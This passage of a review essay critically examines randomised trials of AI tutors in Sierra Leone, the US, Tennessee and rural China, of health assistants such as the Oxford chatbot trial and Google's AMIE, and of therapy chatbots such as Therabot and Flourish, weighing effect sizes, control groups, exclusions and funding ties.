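The LearnLM Team also ran a much larger trial with Fab AI, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026). It included 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 maths classrooms at 12 schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini app that teaches through questions. The rest had their usual lessons. The trial ran from October to December 2025, using Gemini 2.5 Pro at first and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks.

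In these lessons, teachers set the learning objectives, wrote the opening prompts and introduced the topic. Students then worked with Gemini in pairs, sharing a tablet or computer, before the teacher led a class discussion and summed up. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training, so the training alone can't explain the difference in results.

Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others on a test written and administered by an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd. This gain would move a median student to about the 60th percentile. If the lessons made no difference, a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time (p = 0.029). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to nearly half a standard deviation.

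The effect is larger than the 0.16 SD that large American programmes of human tutoring produced, but the tests and countries differ too much for a direct comparison. Many trials fail to get students to use their software, but in this one 69.0% of students reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for over the trial. Almost all messages (97.4%) were on topic, and students focused on getting direct answers in only 5.0% of conversations.

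Students with higher starting scores gained more, with the benefit rising by 0.195 SD for each additional standard deviation in starting score. If that relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 SD, and a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06 SD.

The researchers suspect that low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker students back, and say that better explanations or more personalisation alone will not solve this. Working in pairs may have added to the problem if the stronger student did most of the typing, but the trial didn't test that.

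The trial is good evidence that lessons of this kind can work, but it isn't evidence that Gemini adapted to each child, because two children shared every conversation and the software couldn't always identify which of them had made a mistake. Gemini's contribution also can't be separated from the effects of the devices, the work in pairs and the newly planned lessons. Google's researchers acknowledge most of these limits and call the teachers' role essential.

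### Giving children a tutor they don't use

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which American children were expected to work with an AI reading tutor. The children were much younger than the students in Sierra Leone, where the teacher made Gemini part of the lesson. One trial had 174 children in after-school programmes in District A, and the other had 181 children during the school day in District B. In each trial, more than 80% of the children were economically disadvantaged.

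In each trial, the control group worked with the AI tutor alone, while the treatment group also had a human helper. The helpers were programme staff in District A and middle school students who were good readers in District B. They chatted with the children, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but didn't teach reading. This help left about 15 minutes of each session for the software instead of 30. According to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), the researchers thought children working alone might make more progress because they would spend more time on the platform.

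The opposite happened, because many of the children working alone never used it:

| Children working without a helper | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used the AI tutor | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Average use per week | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra use per week with a helper | About 1 minute | 4.4 minutes |

The platform's provider says children usually start to benefit at 30 minutes a week. Helpers also increased the number of stories children read by 71% in District A and 80% in District B, but from a very low base. In District A, the average rose from 0.28 to 0.48 stories a week. The helpers didn't improve reading scores in either district.

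The trials don't show whether the platform can teach reading, because hardly anyone used it enough and every group had access to it. They do show that an offer of personal help may not reach the children who need it most. In the control groups, children who used the tutor tended to have higher reading scores and were less likely to receive special education. Adults may have had good reasons to excuse some children, but everyone was supposed to take part when the trials began.

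A developer could respond by making the tutor more entertaining, which might be worthwhile if the children then read more. But time on the platform is only a means to more reading, and a tutor can hold a child's attention without teaching her much. Accelerate, an American education nonprofit, funded the trials, and the Smith Richardson Foundation and a fellowship programme also supported the research.

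Compulsory sessions solve only part of this problem. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, during daily sessions for students who were behind in maths. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included practice software without a chatbot.

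The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) over a school year, an average that includes students who had improved enough to leave the sessions. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for students who took part for the whole second year. But they would have expected similar gains from practice on Khan Academy without AI, and students made little use of the chatbot, Khanmigo. The result therefore supports regular practice but doesn't show that Khanmigo added much to it.

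In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan chooses 0.14 as the number to "anchor on". It is a reasonable estimate for students who take part in the whole programme, but it doesn't measure what the AI tutor contributed. Khan Academy did not design or run the trial. The funders were the Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty policies.

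Shorter trials have found larger effects. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools, where two sessions a week with a maths chatbot on WhatsApp produced a gain of about 0.36 SD. They also cite a Harvard trial in which students gained roughly twice as much from a purpose-built physics tutor as from a well-designed class, on a test taken straight afterwards. In both trials, the lesson consisted of working with the tutor, so students couldn't easily ignore it.

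How a school builds AI help into practice exercises may matter as much as the help itself. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) combined AI help with mastery practice, in which students keep going until they get three questions in a row right. Mastery practice alone didn't improve results on a delayed test. Adding AI help improved them somewhat, mostly on material the students had practised, but the gain was only marginally significant.

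### Adaptive practice in rural China

Most of these trials compare an AI tutor with something very different, so they can't show whether a gain came from adapting to the student. In *Putting AI to the Test*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) made a more useful comparison by randomly assigning 315 primary school classes in rural China, with 8,647 students, to one of three groups. The first group used maths software that used AI to tailor practice to each student. The second used software that didn't adapt, and the third did other educational activities without the software.

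The adaptive software produced no significant improvement, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but trivial gains. The result held for easy and hard questions and for students with low, medium and high starting scores. Students in the middle third may have done worse with the adaptive software than with the ordinary version, although the researchers are cautious about this.

Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Impact* list gives the paper's publication date as December 2026, but the trial's public registry entry, Loyalka (2021), *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech*, shows that students used the software from April to June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The result therefore doesn't show that a current chatbot tutor would fail in the same schools. Ten weeks is also a short time to change a child's maths score.

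This result counts against the assumption that matching practice to a student's level necessarily helps. The software may have estimated students' levels poorly, or ordinary exercises may already have been about right for most of the class. Either problem could also affect a newer tutor that converses fluently. A company that claims its personalisation works should test the product against a version with personalisation turned off.

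### What an average gain means for one child

Every result so far is an average over a group. That average is the right starting point for a school buying a tutor for a thousand students, but the parents of the fourteen-year-old with the bracket problems want to know whether she would do better with the tutor than without it.

Suppose a student would score Y₁ on a test after a month with an AI tutor and Y₀ after the same month without it. The tutor's effect on her score is Y₁ − Y₀, but researchers can observe only one of the two scores because she either uses the tutor that month or doesn't. A randomised trial estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀ across a group, but not the effect on any one student.

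A tutor that raises the average score by 2.6 points may not have helped every student. Each student might have gained 2.6 points, or 70% might have gained 8 points while 30% lost 10 (0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 10 = 2.6). A school might accept the second outcome, but it would be hard to call that tutor aligned to each student.

The Eedi results leave just as much uncertainty about how many students would do better with one tutor than the other. Out of 100 students who have made a mistake, about 61 would get the next topic's first question right after a session with a human tutor, and about 66 after a supervised session with LearnLM. It might be that 61 students would succeed with either tutor and five more only with LearnLM. But the totals would be the same if 27 succeeded with either tutor, 34 only with the human and 39 only with LearnLM. The first case is probably much closer to the truth, because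 a student who understands the material should succeed with either tutor, but the percentages alone can't rule out the second.

Researchers can compare groups of students to see which students benefit more. In the Sierra Leone trial, researchers compared students by starting score and found that weaker students gained little. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups of students, but their trial could have detected only large ones. Each group's result is still an average, and two students with the same starting score may differ in how well they read, how easily they give up and whether they have a quiet place to work.

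Low use makes averages even harder to interpret. When half of the children never open a tutor, a small average effect could mean that the tutor does little for anyone, or that it helps the children who use it a lot more than the average suggests. Comparing users with non-users doesn't show which is true, because the children who used the reading tutor were already stronger readers.

A platform can learn more about a single student by giving her both kinds of help many times, in random order. The Eedi trial did this on a small scale, since the same student could get a human tutor one day and LearnLM the next. With enough sessions, a platform might find that she does better with two hints before an explanation than with five. But she carries what she learns in one session into the next, so the sessions aren't independent experiments. The method works much better for small choices, such as when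 the tutor should stop asking questions, than for deciding whether she should have an AI tutor at all.

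## Trials of health assistants with patients and the public

Whether a health assistant helps depends partly on how people use it. The man with the dizzy spells has to decide what to type, understand the reply and act on it, and he may do all of this badly even if the model is good at answering medical questions. The outside testers of ChatGPT Health typed in the cases themselves, which doesn't show how well patients would use it, so researchers also have to give an assistant to ordinary people and check what they decide.

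### An Oxford trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E and an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and the researchers merged their lists.

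The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each person played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. The team collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024, and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

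| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | About 47% (estimate) | About 43% |

The control group's 47% is an estimate, based on its odds of naming a relevant condition being 1.76 times those of people using a model. If a third of the model users' answers were right, their odds were 0.5 and the control group's were 0.88, which gives 0.88/1.88, or about 47%. The model users were clearly worse than the control group at naming conditions, though the paper's abstract describes them as no better.

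The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Most people in every group chose wrongly, and they tended to choose too little care. Poor communication can't fully explain these errors, because the models were often wrong even when given the full case. GPT-4o chose correctly 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%.

People who had used GPT-4o were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, so a company that surveyed only its users would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

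### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a relevant condition came up at any point in the conversation, which makes it possible to see where the models' knowledge was lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the model alone to the model in conversation. It fell by at least another 34 points from the conversation to the person's final answer, so the larger loss came after the model's replies had included something relevant.

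To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The user added symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked, but not in the other nine. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which might have pointed to gallstones. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

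The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model advised a user in Britain to call a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

Finally, users had to pick from the conditions the model had suggested. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, and 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

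In two GPT-4o conversations about the headache scenario, both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told that user to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, so the messages differed in the detail that mattered most, although Bean and colleagues present them as similar messages that received inconsistent responses. GPT-4o's reply to the second user was still inadequate, because a severe headache with a stiff neck is reason enough to ask how the headache began.

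The scoring may exaggerate some of these losses. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that listed six possibilities had more chances of a match than a person who named one or two. This doesn't affect the comparison between model users and the control group, because both groups answered in the same way.

Neither of two tests without human participants would have predicted the result. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models usually reached the pass mark of 60%, but in several scenarios they scored above 80% while real users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did best in different scenarios than people. Their results also varied much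 less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either all ten times or never. A newer model might play a patient more convincingly.

### Acted patients and old models

The participants were acting as patients from a script. They earned £2.25 and faced no harm if they chose wrongly, so some may not have tried very hard. A real patient can also answer questions that a script doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse after meals. In other ways the trial was easier than real life, because participants could read every important fact on the screen and weren't frightened or in pain. The control group was acting too, so acting alone doesn't explain why people with a model did worse at naming conditions than people with a search engine.

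All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt that this will necessarily help users. Their results support that doubt for naming conditions, because the models alone were already right 94.9% of the time and more medical knowledge could have added at most about five points. This reasoning doesn't apply to judging urgency, where the models had much more room to improve.

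The most serious objection is that these were general chatbots that mostly left users to decide what to mention. Doctors instead interview patients, because patients often don't know which symptoms are important. An assistant built to do the same might elicit much of what the Oxford participants left out.

### Newer assistants that ask questions

Google's *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports four studies in which a total of 163 people brought their own health questions to a language model. Participants valued being asked for details, even when it delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded, randomised comparison, they rated a "Wayfinding AI" that asked for context as more helpful, relevant and tailored than a baseline model.

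A much larger experiment offered 5,960 American adults help preparing for a medical appointment through the Google Health app. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that led people through structured preparation. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations found the agents more comprehensive and better fitted to each patient's health context, and judged all the systems about equally safe. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, but they answered the survey right after the conversation, before they could know whether the preparation had helped.

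*SymptomAI* (2026) describes a trial that comes closer to addressing the first half of the Oxford problem, what the system learns from the user. Researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five kinds of symptom conversation, some led by the user and others by agents instructed to ask follow-up questions. They hypothesized that at least one of these agents would be more likely to include the right one among its top five diagnoses. This outcome doesn't measure what users conclude from the list of diagnoses, which is where the Oxford participants lost the most accuracy.

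*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of systems that question patients before a consultation, describes a randomised trial in China of a chatbot called PreA, with 2,138 participants at two centres. PreA took a patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients used PreA without help from staff, compared with 4.41 minutes when they did not use it. Patients and the people caring for them rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5 with PreA and 3.44 without it.

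Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot first, so only the doctors saved time. The comparison also somewhat favored PreA, because specialists in the control group received a report with only the patient's age and sex. A one-page questionnaire might have produced some of the same gain.

These results suggest that asking questions probably gives an assistant, or the doctor who reads its report, better information about the patient. It is still unknown whether the whole Oxford gap persists with newer models, because researchers can see the gap only by comparing the model's answer with the person's final decision.

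### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The strongest evidence about real patients comes from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which tested AMIE, a Google system designed to conduct medical conversations. The study appeared first in March and then in *The Lancet* in October. The patients had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Each had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before the visit, and their doctor then received the transcript and a summary.

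AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no extra medical training. Its design makes it behave more like a doctor than the Oxford chatbots did. During the conversation it keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses these to choose its next question. It then summarises the information it has gathered, invites corrections, and suggests possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor.

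A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if the conversation was distressing the patient, if AMIE's replies could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. None of the 100 completed conversations met any of these criteria. Two of the 100 patients never had their appointment, which left 98 for the analysis.

None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate 100 conversations would pass without a stop roughly one time in 20. A conversation could also contain mistakes without meeting the criteria for stopping it. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising doctors corrected or added to as many as six conversations. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients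 before GPs* lists one conversation in which AMIE made something up and five in which clinical information had to be added.

The March version counts only three such remarks, but describes them. One supervisor checked symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE for treating a past operation as a future one. The second remark matters most for a product without a supervisor, because a patient who doesn't know when to go to hospital may wait too long, even if nothing in the conversation looks dangerous.

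Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, as follows:

| Position in AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

These are good results for a system that could not examine patients or see their records. But the final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE, because the treating doctors could read its list before the appointment. In the 44 cases where a doctor had read the transcript and completed the survey, doctors reported in 57% of responses that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis. If AMIE's suggestion influenced the doctor and the symptoms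 then went away, the recorded diagnosis would match AMIE's whether or not it was right. Accuracy was also high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, which limits how much of the overall accuracy this influence could explain.

The 90% is higher than the roughly 69% of Oxford conversations in which a relevant condition came up, which fits the idea that a system loses less information if it takes a proper history. The comparison is loose, because AMIE could list seven conditions while the Oxford models mentioned about two, and the patients and illnesses were different. The study also provides almost no evidence about the second loss, because every patient later saw a doctor, so nobody had to act on AMIE's list alone.

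The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients who talked to AMIE did better than they would have with a questionnaire or with nothing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it. Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication for Google on 8 October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The improvement in the title is still a hope. Doctors said in interviews that they built rapport more quickly with patients who had used AMIE, but the researchers interviewed only the ten doctors who had seen the most patients in the study, and testing whether AMIE improves relationships would require a group of patients who didn't use it.

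The patients were also easier to help than the general public. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health, which leaves out the people who use therapy chatbots. Participants needed adequate English and a computer, since the set-up didn't work on phones. They accounted for about 7% of the clinic's urgent visits during the study period and were younger than its usual patients. They knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful about what they typed.

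According to Hits Radio, the researchers say that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, said that with such close supervision, it remains unclear how safe the system would be without it. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the company's next step, a trial that should at least supply the missing comparison.

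### Asking as part of serving the patient

Aligning a health assistant to an individual patient depends on history-taking as well as on the model's values, so alignment is hard to separate from accuracy. The assistant can take into account only what it knows about the patient, and if it never asks, it has to rely on what the patient thinks to mention. Patients who know little medicine are more likely to leave out relevant facts and get advice that doesn't suit them.

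Doctors have long relied on asking patients questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an old outpatient study in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models are badly suited to asking such questions, because their basic training teaches them to continue the text they have and not to notice what is missing from it. This is a plausible explanation for why chatbots tend to answer too soon, but it can't be a fixed limit, since AMIE keeps a list of missing information and asks about it.

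Some of the details patients leave out have little to do with diagnosis but affect whether they can follow the advice. Blinded raters judged AMIE's plans for tests and treatment about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues think this is partly because the doctors had more context. The man with the dizzy spells might get a correct recommendation to visit a clinic that he can't reach without driving. To give him advice he can use, the assistant has to find out whether he lives alone, whether he has fallen and how he would get to the clinic.

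Medical records can't replace these questions. In two of the Boston conversations, the patient wanted help with something other than the complaint on file. One concerned pregnancy and the other mental health, so the researchers had to exclude both. An assistant that relied on the booking would have prepared both patients to discuss the wrong problem.

Asking questions also has drawbacks. A long interview will put some people off, and others have good reasons to keep things to themselves. Fewer than half of the Boston patients felt confident that AMIE would keep their information confidential. In an emergency, even a useful question can waste time. An assistant should ask when the answer could change its advice, explain why it is asking, and let the patient decline. With the sudden headache, one question about how it started would be enough before sending the student to hospital.

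The assistant also needs to check what the patient has understood, because the Oxford participants often saw a relevant condition and left it out of their answers. After telling the man not to stop his tablets before he has spoken to the surgery, it could ask him what he plans to do tonight. If he says he will skip just this one dose, the correct advice hasn't worked, and the assistant can explain it again before he misses the dose.

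## Trials of chatbots for people in mental distress

The AMIE study in Boston excluded patients whose main complaint was a mental health problem. Other teams have run trials with people in distress, for whom a bad reply is more likely to do harm. The best-known trial compared a chatbot with a waiting list and excluded some of the people at greatest risk. Both choices limit what it can show about a product that anyone can download.

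### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot, a therapy chatbot, since 2019. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), they trained it on invented dialogues between a therapist and a patient. The dialogues followed cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

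*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, March 2025) reports on 210 American adults with symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot app and 104 to an eight-week waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and for another four weeks they could use it without prompts.

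The main measure of depression was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, the average score had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group, so the estimated benefit was 3.5 points. Symptoms of anxiety and disordered eating also fell significantly more in the Therabot group, and all three sets of symptoms remained lower at eight weeks.

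Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports more striking figures, with falls of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These are changes within the Therabot group, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. On depression, people on the waiting list, who did not use the app, improved 43% as much as the Therabot group. Dartmouth also describes the participants as diagnosed, but they answered online adverts and qualified through questionnaires about their own symptoms.

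Staff checked the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The app also showed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line when it detected dangerous content.

Users sent about 260 messages each, and staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. Corrections were rare, but staff also made 15 safety interventions among 106 people, or about one for every seven people. At that rate, there would be about 14,000 interventions if 100,000 similar people used the app for as long, and a company without staff on call would make none of them. The interventions were too few to explain much of the average improvement, though they may have prevented the worst outcomes. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, said that no generative AI agent is "ready to operate fully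 autonomously in mental health".

### The people who could not take part

According to *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of a trial registration, the trial admits only adults and excludes people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis.

These exclusions protected people, but they also removed some of those a chatbot is most likely to harm. Suppose a chatbot helps 95 of every 100 users and makes the other five worse, because it agrees with a paranoid belief or encourages a reckless plan during a manic episode. If the researchers screen out those five, their trial will find only benefits, but a public app without screening will reach all 100. The Therabot trial therefore can't show whether the app is safe for someone with psychosis.

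The 15 interventions also show that some participants had suicidal thoughts despite screening. People can get much worse within eight weeks, and some may not disclose how they feel on the first day.

Using a waiting list as a control makes some exclusions hard to avoid, since few ethics committees would let researchers ask an actively suicidal person to wait two months. Researchers could include more people at high risk by giving everyone ordinary care and giving half of them the chatbot as well, although they would still need staff to monitor the conversations.

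### Why a waiting list flatters a treatment

People often volunteer for a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would recover somewhat without help. Random assignment accounts for this recovery because it happens in both groups. But participants still know which group they are in and rate their own symptoms, which can bias the results.

The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms have bothered someone in the past two weeks and scores each answer from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Someone who has spent six hours with a likeable app might choose "several days" for poor sleep instead of "more than half the days", which lowers the score by one point. The same shift on three or four questions would produce the whole 3.5-point difference. People on the waiting list may feel disappointed, or may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the app soon. Either could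 keep their scores higher than if they had never joined the trial.

The Therabot group also got daily prompts and a sense that somebody was paying attention, so a simpler app with friendly reminders might have provided some of the same benefit. The researchers did not assign anyone to a human therapist for comparison. Dartmouth quotes the senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, as saying the results are comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy, but that comparison relies on other studies with different patients. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control, a comparison group that also gets some kind of help.

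Comparison with a waiting list tests whether the intervention as a whole is better than nothing. That matters for people who would otherwise get no treatment, and almost 75% of the Therabot group had no other treatment.

Trials with more demanding comparisons have had mixed results. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The therapy group did somewhat better on depression and anxiety, but the differences were not statistically significant. With about 60 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it doesn't show that ordinary ChatGPT is just as good.

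*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Schoshani and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 weeks of an AI platform with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list among distressed university students in Israel. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that the AI group had lower anxiety scores at 12 weeks than the therapy group.

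This is a much harder test than comparison with a waiting list, but the platform, Kai.ai, combined a chatbot with human support. A news release on EurekAlert! says that it has a human support team at all hours and alerts them when it detects acute distress. The researchers think it is probably "best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

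### A year with a maternal health chatbot

*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in *JAMA Network Open* that found no benefit. The trial enrolled 400 people across the United States between October 2023 and December 2024. All were pregnant or had a baby under six months old, and all belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. The researchers randomly gave half access to a generative AI chatbot about maternal health and offered the other half a monthly children's book.

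| Outcome after 12 months | Chatbot group minus book group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7, from 0 to 21) | 0.10 | −0.77 to 0.96 |
| Depression (PHQ-9, from 0 to 27) | −0.23 | −1.05 to 0.59 |

A negative number favours the chatbot. The intervals rule out an average benefit of much more than one point on either scale. The groups also didn't differ significantly in emergency visits, check-ups after birth, use of effective contraception or hours of sleep.

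The maternal trial can't rule out a substantial benefit for the mothers who were depressed, even though the 3.5-point benefit found for Therabot lies far outside the maternal trial's interval for depression. The trial enrolled people because they were pregnant or had a baby, whether or not they were depressed, and someone with few symptoms can't improve much. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that about one in eight women have depressive symptoms around pregnancy and birth. If the chatbot had lowered the scores of one user in eight by 3.5 points and done nothing for the rest, the average benefit would have been 0.44 points, which is well inside the interval.

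The chatbot also did not provide therapy. FindATrial's *A chatbot providing health information for mothers* describes a registered trial that is almost certainly this one, since it has the same age limit and kind of book group. Its chatbot, Rosie, answers health questions and protects users' privacy by not collecting personal information. Such a chatbot can adapt to what a mother types, but it can't check her history for earlier depression. Better health information might prevent some worry, but it is a weak treatment for an illness.

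Research on mothers using Woebot, an app that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, has looked more promising. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) tested the app and reported high engagement and satisfaction. *Mental Health Chatbot Woebot Shown to Help with Postpartum Depression and Anxiety* (Shroff, 2025) reports that a randomised trial found a benefit. The results may differ from those of other chatbots partly because Woebot offers therapy rather than health information.

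As with the American reading tutor, the result of the year-long trial also depends on how much people used the chatbot.

### A student app tested by its makers

Some developers aim to reach people before they become ill. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an app called Flourish with 486 undergraduates at three American institutions in autumn 2024. The app's chatbot, which runs on GPT-4o or its smaller version, asks how the student feels and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting a friend. The researchers randomly assigned students to the app or a waiting list, with the usual campus support still open to them.

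After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also did somewhat better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad measure of wellbeing. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the students were not ill to begin with.

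The positive results are fragile. Six of the eight main measures of wellbeing passed the usual test of significance, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. But testing eight outcomes gives eight chances of a false positive, and none of the six would pass the strictest correction for this, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. Using a waiting list also raises the problem already described, and Cachia and colleagues accept that some of the effect may come from participants feeling supported or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

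The researchers also have a financial interest in the result. Cachia and Zhao work for Flourish Science, which makes the app, and sit on its board. The company describes Zhao as its chief executive and co-founder. A third author, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and owns shares in it. Colleagues without such ties recruited the students and collected the data, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data and code. These steps make the work easier to check, but people with a financial interest in the app still chose what to compare it with.

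Cachia, Zhao and De Freitas also co-wrote *AI-Powered Prevention and Early Intervention for Stress, Depression, and Anxiety*, a randomised trial that the Stanford SCALE Initiative lists as an October 2026 working paper. In the first trial, the app did not change any of the three outcomes named in this title. The company has also registered a trial with 2,500 students, described in Clinical Trials Finder's *A Multi-Institutional Longitudinal Randomized Controlled Trial of Student Well-Being*. That trial again uses a waiting list, but a third group will use the app with a human friend, which should show whether using it with someone adds any benefit.

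### Why heavy use proves little

Cachia and colleagues told the students to use Flourish at least twice a week, and only 43% did so in every two-week period. The paper still treats the students' use as a sign of Flourish's "intrinsic appeal". The students reported their own use. The paper gives an average of 3.49 days a week, but its separate figures for each two-week period imply about 2.6.

Even accurate records of use would be hard to interpret. Therabot's users sometimes wrote more in the middle of the night, and Jacobson took their willingness to start conversations as a sign that they were forming a relationship with the software. Someone kept awake by worry may be getting help when she needs it, or she may be writing to the app instead of telling her family how bad things are, and the number of messages would be the same either way. If she recovers, she may well stop writing, so successful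 treatment can look like a loss of interest.

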